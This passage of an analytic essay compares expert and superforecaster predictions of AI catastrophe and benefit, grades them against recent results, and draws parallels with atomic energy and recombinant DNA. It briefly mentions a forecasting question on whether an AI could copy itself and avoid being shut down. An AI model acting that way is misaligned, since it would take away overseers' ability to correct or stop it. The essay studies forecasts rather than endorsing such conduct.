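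The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and thought it would be hard to kill everyone. The worried participants started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans spread across the continents. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

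The groups also looked for questions whose answers would narrow the gap between them. One of the best was whether testers would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people very unhappy with their lives. The longer period explains only part of this agreement, because the question also covered milder disasters. A reader, Ryan Greenblatt, raised a similar problem with the question about AI displacing humans, since it might also cover a future where people gladly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well.

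Still, even people chosen for their scepticism gave severe harm from AI a 30% chance. Many of them accepted that AI would eventually become enormously powerful but doubted that this would happen soon. The project provides no evidence about hopes for utopia, because these questions covered only bad outcomes. It also can't show how common either view is, because it included only 22 people, chosen for their disagreement.

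### Do the same people expect both?

LEAP's medians don't show how many individual experts expect both more danger and more benefit from capable AI. If 101 experts answered both surveys, at least 51 must have put the chance of a catastrophe under rapid progress at 10% or more, and at least 51 must have forecast a life expectancy of 95 or more. But the two groups could share only one person. The Forecasting Research Institute could find the actual overlap by matching each expert's answers across the two surveys, as it did for Silver's scale, but its published summaries don't include that number.

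The best evidence so far about individuals comes from the ranges they gave on single questions. Across the first LEAP questions that asked for a range, Murphy and colleagues found that individuals' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance, and disagreement between them the other 51%. Among Karger's economists, individual uncertainty made up more than 80% of the variance for 2030 growth. Their pooled forecasts therefore range widely mainly because individual economists were uncertain, not because confident optimists were averaged with confident pessimists. One forecaster said that rapid progress "creates a genuine upside tail" but "also widens uncertainty", since new systems might be costly to install and unreliable in complicated work. This reasoning matches the structural argument, except that the bad outcome that worried this forecaster was disappointing growth rather than catastrophe.

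Experts giving conditional forecasts might also be repeating a story that everyone in the field already knows. When people forecast for "slow" and "rapid" progress in the same survey, the labels alone suggest that effects should be larger under rapid progress. But the experts left life satisfaction and growth in poor countries almost unchanged, although their forecast for life satisfaction may reflect another familiar idea, that money doesn't buy happiness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds that panellists who agree on the direction of AI's effects often disagree deeply about the reasons, which makes it less likely that they are all reciting the same argument. A firmer test would show each scenario to a different, randomly chosen half of the panel, so that nobody could compare the two.

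### Faults in the question about scenarios

How much this matters in practice depends on how likely rapid progress is, and LEAP's first attempt to estimate that likelihood was flawed. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

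titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the difference is large enough to matter. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will recognise it if it comes and 20% will wrongly see it if it doesn't. She should then answer 36%. Her answer is a forecast of her colleagues' votes, and nobody can work back from it to her own belief. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

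The researchers replied that they needed a question they could score in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. They also said the error did not greatly affect their results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. They had corrected the wording by early December 2025, and the report now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists. The error doesn't affect the forecasts of catastrophe and life expectancy, because those questions asked experts to assume a scenario rather than judge how likely it was.

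*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) argues that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress, and that offering it as the lowest option could raise people's expectations. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's researchers, replied that experts could choose the slow scenario as the best match even if they expected less, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached it. AI has since moved closer to being able to do the scenario's programming tasks. In May 2026 the testing organisation METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a person about three hours. The median expert had expected about that much by the end of the year.

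Bouchard's objection also affects how to interpret the catastrophe forecasts. The experts' 2% estimate is for a world that already has a capable artificial assistant by 2030, and nobody on the panel estimated the risk in a world where AI stops improving. If they would have put that risk well below 2%, they see a stronger link between capability and danger than the fivefold rise suggests.

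## How accurate the forecasters have been

Many forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2025 or 2026 can now be checked, unlike forecasts of its effects on the world by 2100. If people who predict both utopia and catastrophe tend to overstate AI's power, the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 should mostly have been too high.

### A tournament from just before ChatGPT

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which Karger's team collected forecasts of threats to humanity. Some questions were about the year 2100, and many others were about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had been resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

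The forecasters' worst surprises were about AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes. The first three rows cover standard tests for language models.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
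| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results had been independent, they would favour the specialists' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, and if they count as a single result, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1.

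Specialists and superforecasters both overestimated progress in climate technology. The median specialist expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 320,000. The actual figure was 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the specialists had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

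The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Perhaps specialists are simply more hopeful about technology, and this happened to make them more accurate about AI. Still, the climate results show that forecasters in 2022 could overrate a technology, even though they underrated AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The "no change" rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who expected dramatic change in every area would have scored badly overall, despite being right about AI.

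Superforecasters have since become bolder, at least about programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster in LEAP's spring 2026 survey expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037.

### A prize problem, 24 years early

The tournament's short-run results don't show which participants expected both extremes from AI. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey are a better group to check for accuracy, because 64% of them gave some probability to both extremes.

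They also estimated when AI would reach 39 milestones, with about 250 people answering for each. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. One milestone was to take a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". The combined forecast in 2023 gave this a 50% chance within 27 years, Grace and colleagues report. (The Clay Mathematics Institute set the Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each.)

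Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The agents took 88 hours and used several million dollars' worth of computing, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

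On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. He found it by working with Claude, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written in the language. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

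The Navier-Stokes proof fits the survey's wording better. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). OpenAI's staff chose the Navier-Stokes problem and directed the agents, which relied heavily on a method that two mathematicians in Spain had developed. But a human who solved the problem would probably have built on that method too.

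The researchers hadn't ruled out such a result. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance over 27 years would imply about 7% over the first three. Their dates also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that outdo people at every task, the combined date was 17 years away for researchers who named the year for a given probability and 34 years away for those who gave the probability for a given year. Even if a different question had halved the 27 years, the forecast would have been about ten years too late.

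LEAP's experts also predicted progress that was too slow, though they had the advantage of forecasting in 2025. According to Murphy and colleagues, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one by 2040. Both 2026 proofs meet that easier standard.

But famous successes are a biased sample, because people notice the milestones that arrive early. A fair test would cover the forecasts for all 39 milestones, including physical jobs such as wiring a new house, which the researchers predicted was 17 years away.

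The researchers' revisions suggest that they had underestimated AI's progress in more than mathematics. Of the 32 milestones that had also appeared in the 2022 survey, 21 had earlier forecasts in 2023. The date by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after shifting by only a year between 2016 and 2022. One large revision can be a sensible response to news, and 2023 was an eventful year for AI. But people who habitually exaggerate a technology should have to move their forecasts later.

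### People who fear the worst, on the year ahead

Forecasters who worry about catastrophe have also made predictions specific enough to grade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through social media or an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030, and three quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to something like human extinction. Epoch doesn't report how many also expected an extremely good outcome, so some may have worried about catastrophe without expecting utopia.

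| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
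| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were too optimistic about one of the five tests, almost exactly right about two and too pessimistic about the other two. They greatly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch calculates that revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even if it had tripled from there, as some of them expected, it would have reached only $19 billion.

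The forecasters most clearly overestimated public concern. They expected the public to become alarmed much sooner than it did. Epoch's reviewer says this looks a bit like technologists' common fault of overrating the importance of their own technology.

Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer. For the five tests, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did, which is about what good calibration would produce. For revenue, only 58% did. (Everyone was predicting the same few results, so this is much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate forecasts would be.)

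People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on the tests as those who expected it later. A year of test scores therefore did little to settle which group was right about the longer run.

### What hasn't appeared in the economy

A test score measures what a machine can do, not how much it changes the world. So far AI has changed the economy much less than one might expect from its test scores.

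In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve economic model to estimate AI's effect on the US economy by the third quarter of 2026. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. But he estimated that this construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because the companies imported most of the equipment. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%.

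These numbers cover the effect of building AI and leave out any gain from using it. Furman thinks the signs of such gains are "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists, also found small effects on productivity and jobs in data available around June. It concluded that the recent rise in US productivity growth had mostly begun before generative AI spread. Most firms weren't using AI very intensively, or at all. The economists still think large and lasting effects are likely.

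The AI companies' revenue that surprised Epoch's forecasters, $30.4 billion, is also less than a thousandth of US GDP.

Whether this counts against people who predict both utopia and catastrophe depends on what they predicted for 2026. *AI 2027*, which has one ending where humanity goes extinct and another that is much more hopeful, made dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's own review, found that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. It also found that OpenAI's valuation was behind schedule and that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted. The slower research speedup matters most, because the scenario depends on AI improving itself.

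Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow adoption, which would explain the small economic effects seen so far. But someone who expects explosive growth only once AI can do most research would also expect small effects at this stage. Anyone who thought AI would have transformed the economy by 2026 was wrong, but the record so far is little evidence of who is right about 2040.

### Why good forecasts of ability don't confirm either extreme

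Suppose two people both expect AI to outdo the best mathematicians soon, but one gives catastrophe a 20% chance and the other 0.1%. If AI then proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would not show whose estimate was better, because both expected AI to become that capable. The sceptics and worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project were in much the same position, since they agreed about AI's future abilities but not about the danger.

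The new proofs are some evidence that AI will be very powerful, so anyone who doubted that should raise their estimate somewhat. But mathematics is an unusually easy field for AI to succeed in, because a proof needs no factory, clinical trial or permit, and a computer can check it. Quanta Magazine notes that the Navier-Stokes result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids are made of molecules and the equations treat them as perfectly smooth.

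Some forecasts concerned abilities more directly related to danger. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025. OpenAI did so. A model can be rated "high" if it gives people with basic scientific training meaningful help in creating such a threat. The rating doesn't measure how easily an attacker could overcome the other obstacles.

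According to *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), the accuracy of long-run forecasts is hard to judge because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

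That result weakens both the claim that worried people are simply bad forecasters and the claim that the best forecasters have seen the danger. But it doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero, and luck in the short-run scores would make a larger correlation look smaller. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.15.

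More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

### Forecasters with one big idea

Grace and colleagues warn that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly, and cite Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. The hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities than the foxes and were less accurate, especially on long-run questions in their own specialties.

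Tetlock's typical hedgehog was too sure of one outcome. A specialist with a grand theory of AI and a forecast for 2100 resembles his worst forecasters in other ways, but not in this one if they say that AI could turn out either very well or very badly. On many of Tetlock's questions, experts divided their probability among more of something, less of it and no real change. A hedgehog would put nearly all of it on one of these. Yampolskiy, with his 99% chance of catastrophe, fits that description much better than a researcher who gives 10% to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one.

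However, forecasters can be unsure whether AI will turn out well or badly and still be dogmatic about how powerful it will be. One who gives 45% to utopia and 45% to catastrophe is 90% sure that AI will change everything. She is relying on one big idea, and she will be badly wrong if the outcome is ordinary. Amodei's forecast of either destruction or a great future comes close to this, though his essays are more careful.

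So Tetlock's warning applies to how much total probability a person puts on the two extremes, and hardly at all to her mentioning both. The typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey put most of the probability on outcomes in between.

It is also unclear how far Tetlock's results apply to AI. Political and economic conditions often change little, which favors cautious forecasters. Language models have changed very fast since 2022, and the superforecasters underestimated them more than the specialists did. The superforecasters had earned their title mostly on questions about world affairs. Nobody has published a comparison of hedgehogs and foxes on these AI questions.

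Tetlock found a weakness in foxes, too. When he had experts think through detailed scenarios, such as the ways Canada might break up or hold together, the foxes were more easily swayed by them. They found so many futures plausible that their probabilities added up to well over 100%. So an open-minded person could overrate the chances of both utopia and catastrophe from AI without holding any big idea, much as support theory would predict.

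## Nuclear fission and recombinant DNA

Enough time has passed to check some predictions of both benefit and harm from older technologies, which we can't yet do for predictions about AI in 2100. In the early 1900s, leading scientists said that the energy inside atoms could bring abundance or ruin. In 1974, leading biologists described, in milder terms, both benefits and dangers of recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. People remember these predictions partly because both technologies proved powerful, so the two cases can't show how often such predictions come true. We can still use them to see how much the forecasters knew at the time and which parts they got right.

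### Atomic energy before anyone could release it

In 1903, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. By measuring the heat and estimating how long the radium would last, physicists could work out how much energy it held. The amount was enormous, but they had no way to release it faster.

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects the hopes and fears of the decades that followed. Newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. The British chemist Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactive decay with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, warned in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. Pierre Curie said in his 1905 Nobel lecture that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands, though he expected new knowledge to do more good than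 harm.

Soddy made his fullest prediction of both utopia and catastrophe in a book of lectures, *Interpretation of Radium* (Soddy, 1909). He showed his audience a bottle of uranium oxide that cost about £1 and, by his estimate, held as much energy as 900 tons of coal. People who could release that energy might "thaw the frozen poles" and make the world "one smiling Garden of Eden", but a single mistake could throw them back to the beginnings of civilisation. He told this as a fanciful story about a lost ancient race, and admitted that scientists had "no hint of how even to begin".

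Splitting every uranium atom in that bottle would release about as much energy as 1,100 tons of coal, so Soddy had the scale right. He was partly lucky, because he was thinking of ordinary radioactive decay, which gives off only about a quarter as much. He was wrong to suppose that nearly all matter might serve as fuel in the same way. The American physicist Robert Millikan later pointed out that most elements are in their most stable state and would give off no energy if they broke up. He concluded that people could never do any "titanic physical damage". His physics was better than Soddy's, but he overlooked the amount of uranium in the earth's crust and the energy released by joining light atoms.

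In *The World Set Free*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1914) turned Soddy's idea into a story with dated events. He dedicated the novel to Soddy's book and had a professor in the story deliver parts of that book almost word for word.

| Event | Date in the novel | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist releases atomic energy in a laboratory | 1933 | Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938 |
| Atomic engines enter industry | 1953 | A Soviet reactor supplied electricity in 1954 |
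| Aircraft drop atomic bombs on cities | 1956 | 1945 |
| Shocked governments form a world state | After the war | It hasn't happened |

These dates are less impressive than they look. Wells wrote in a 1921 preface that he had put the war late partly to give the chemists time, and that 2056 might do as well as 1956. His bombs also burn like small volcanoes, losing half their force every 17 days, while a real atomic bomb releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second.

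Other scientists knew just as little about when atomic energy would come. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that it was inevitable, and might come soon or in a century. He asked whether people would use it for good or for self-destruction. The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to travel to the moon before they had atomic energy, but the bomb came 24 years before the first moon landing.

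The most extreme fear was that one experiment might set off all the matter on earth. Rutherford had joked about this in 1903, but he later told a friend that he slept soundly, because the earth is so old that it would already have happened if it were possible. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States built its first atomic bombs, calculated that a bomb couldn't ignite the air. They could calculate this only because they had learned how nuclear reactions work, which Soddy didn't know in 1903.

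### "Moonshine", and the physicist who disagreed

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. The qualification soon got lost. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, said experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford may have invited this reading, since according to his biographer A. S. Eve, he added that people were unlikely ever to manage it.

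He had a good argument. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* explains that speeding up the particles took far more energy than splitting the atoms released. His colleagues had split lithium by firing protons at it, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles). But only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experimenters used about six million times as much energy as they got out.

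Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr soon said similar things. Bohr remarked in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote useful atomic energy seemed. They were right about the method they knew, but they could not rule out one that nobody had thought of yet. Rutherford seems to have sensed this. Around 1930 he had quietly suggested to a British defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he said that neutrons opened up new possibilities.

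The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had read Wells's novel in 1932. The next year, in London, he read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech and began to look for a way round the argument. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a single neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight, without anyone having to aim them. After 80 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as atoms in a pound of uranium.

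Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because Wells had shown him what it might lead to. But he didn't know of any element that would sustain the reaction. His favourite candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because someone had published a wrong mass for helium. He tried and failed to raise £2,000 to test the elements one by one. Much of what his patent described depended on particles that don't exist or reactions that don't work, so it was reasonable for a physicist to ignore him in 1934.

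The missing element turned out to be uranium. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at it in Berlin, expecting to produce radium, which is slightly lighter, but found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, like a drop of liquid, and released about 200 million electronvolts, compared with only a few from a chemical reaction. By the spring of 1939, several teams had shown that each split also released extra neutrons.

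### Forecasts made after the discovery

Even then, experts disagreed about whether a chain reaction was possible. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi called it a remote possibility, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book that warns of extinction by AI. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi objected that this was not remote. In December 1942, Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago.

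Frisch had meanwhile moved to Britain, where he and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, wrote a secret report for the government. Earlier calculations had seemed to rule out a bomb, but Frisch and Peierls (1940) pointed out in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would behave differently if someone could separate it from the rest.

| Forecast in March 1940 | What happened |
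|---|---|
| A bomb would need about one pound of uranium-235 | The Hiroshima bomb contained about 140 pounds of enriched uranium |
| It would explode like 1,000 tons of dynamite | It exploded like about 15,000 tons |
| Separating the uranium could take several months, at best | The first bombs were ready after more than five years |
| The blast would probably cover the centre of a big city | It did |
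| For days, anyone who entered the area would die | Many people entered Hiroshima within a day and survived |

The two physicists were right that a bomb would work, and roughly right about what it would do to a city. Some of their numbers were badly wrong, but their largest error was in the amount of uranium, which they had named as their only real uncertainty.

Knowing the mechanism made the forecasts much better. Between 1903 and 1938, scientists knew how much energy atoms held but could only guess whether anyone would ever release it, and their estimates of when ranged from soon to never. Fifteen months after the discovery of fission, Frisch and Peierls could name the material, describe how to set it off and list the likely effects. By 1940, anyone hearing the forecasts had reason to act, whereas in 1910 they had reason only to think that atomic energy might matter one day.

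The forecast is harder to score because the British government acted on it, and so it helped to bring about what it predicted. Frisch and Peierls feared that Germany might already be building a bomb, and thought the best defence was to threaten Germany with another. Germany never came close to a bomb, but the British government set up a committee whose final report in 1941 had a significant influence on the American programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

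### Who promised electricity too cheap to meter?

The most famous promise about atomic energy came in 1954, when Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected the children to know of great famines only from history and to live far longer than their parents.

Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that Strauss had meant fusion, which joins atoms instead of splitting them. His agency was studying fusion in secret, so he couldn't have named it. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Thomas Wellock, finds no support for this in Strauss's papers. His staff's suggestions for the speech dealt with reactors and related work. A few days later, when radio interviewers asked him about power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission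 reactors, he repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very distant prospect.

It was not an expert consensus, though. Strauss said in the speech that he was giving his personal opinion. The president of an electricity company in Cleveland called the idea "a myth", and the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion.

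The company president explained that fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for 20% of the bill, free fuel will cut it by 20%, and the customer will still pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. Soddy had made a similar mistake when he compared his £1 bottle with 900 tons of coal. He was right about the energy, but he had left out the cost of the machine needed to turn it into something useful.

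### How the two extremes turned out

Nuclear power has brought a large benefit, but nothing like the Garden of Eden. Britain opened Calder Hall, which Chemistry World describes as the first full-scale commercial nuclear power station, in 1956. Nuclear power now supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s, and about two thirds of France's. Atomic engines power submarines and some large ships, but people don't commute in atomic cars like those in Wells's novel.

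Nuclear weapons have done enormous harm, though far less than they could have. The two bombs that the United States dropped in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and still has about 12,000, but no country has used one in war since 1945.

Nuclear war has sometimes been close. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain reportedly wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

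The absence of nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 46% chance of avoiding one for that long. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 93%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely if the lower figure is right, and the near-misses are evidence for the higher one.

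Neither of Soddy's extremes has happened, and atomic bombs have not devastated civilisation by Bostrom's definition. But someone who said in 1910 that atomic energy would be enormously important, for good and ill, was right, although most people who had heard Rutherford in 1933 would have doubted that prediction.

### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1973, biologists used enzymes to cut DNA, joined pieces from different species and put the result into a bacterium, which copied the new DNA every time it divided. They had made bacteria that carried toad genes, so they knew the method worked, whereas nobody in Soddy's time knew whether atomic energy could be harnessed.

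Eleven scientists, including several who had developed the method, soon signed a letter asking others throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

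They worried mainly about *E. coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories used. It commonly lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. An engineered gene might therefore spread among people, animals or plants, and perhaps cause more cancer. They gave no probabilities, and they acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause might mean losing some worthwhile research.

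The letter mentioned the benefits only briefly, as help with "important theoretical and practical biological problems". Two months earlier, the Nobel laureate geneticist Joshua Lederberg had been bolder, predicting that the method could change how drug companies made insulin and antibiotics. As with atomic energy, both the hopes and the fears came from the leaders of the field, although few of them predicted utopia or the end of civilisation.

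The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the recombinant DNA pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and reports that everyone observed it despite many protests. Time's *Doomsday* says the nearest precedent was in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that Germany might use.

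In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with some lawyers and journalists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, written 25 years later, describes the meeting as "contentious and grueling". The scientists agreed to lift the pause on most experiments, keep a few off limits, and match the precautions to the danger. For the riskier permitted experiments, they wanted sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside.

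The US National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of the country's medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. It began to relax them two years later, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments.

The benefits came quickly. In 1978, scientists at the company Genentech and a California hospital produced human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in October 1982. Insulin from pigs and cattle already kept most diabetics alive, so this first product changed less than it might seem. Growth hormone made in bacteria, introduced in 1985, made a clearer difference. It replaced hormone taken from the pituitary glands of corpses, which had infected some of the children treated with it with a fatal brain disease. Vaccines, clotting factors for haemophiliacs and many cancer drugs have followed, and few biology laboratories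 could now work without the method.

Around 1980, magazines presented interferon, a protein that cells make to fight viruses, as a possible cure for cancer. Genetically engineered bacteria were soon producing plenty of it, but it helped with only a few cancers and some viral infections.

### Why did no epidemic come?

In more than fifty years, nobody has traced an epidemic to the kind of engineered bacteria that worried Berg and his colleagues. People still disagree about whether the danger was never great, the precautions worked or the world was lucky.

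There is good evidence that scientists overestimated the danger of ordinary experiments. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* had lived in dishes for decades and lost much of its ability to live in people. When volunteers drank it, it died out within days. In 1977, biologists discovered that animal genes are broken up by stretches of DNA that bacteria can't remove, so bacteria usually can't make working proteins from those genes. Two years later, researchers exposed mice to bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus.

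Relaxing the rules was also a rough test of whether they were needed. If strict precautions had been preventing serious harm, accidents should have become more common as regulators removed those precautions and the number of laboratories grew. No epidemic followed, but regulators relaxed the rules mainly for experiments that already looked safe, so this is weak evidence about the experiments they continued to restrict.

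Luck is unlikely to explain why ordinary recombinant DNA experiments haven't started an epidemic, but it could explain why the most dangerous ones haven't. Suppose scientists have done a million ordinary experiments, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an epidemic. About ten epidemics would be expected, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose they have done only a hundred of the most dangerous experiments, each with a 1% chance. The chance of no epidemic would be 37%, so a clean record would prove very little about whether those experiments are safe.

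Pathogens can escape from laboratories. In 1978, smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer, a year after the last natural case in the world. A flu strain that had vanished in the 1950s spread around the world in 1977, probably because of a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Neither incident involved recombinant DNA, but both show that fear of a laboratory epidemic was reasonable.

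The pause also applied only to scientists who worked in the open. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme that engineered anthrax and plague bacteria to resist antibiotics, the sort of work the 1974 letter had asked everyone to put off. The Asilomar organisers were worried about accidents and had left biological weapons off the agenda, and their rules could not stop a government that wanted a dangerous microbe.

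The evidence so far doesn't settle where COVID-19 came from, but the answer might change this score. Many scientists think the virus came from animals. Others suspect a laboratory accident, and some of those suspect the virus was engineered. If they are right, the feared catastrophe did happen, but 45 years later and with a virus instead of a gut bacterium.

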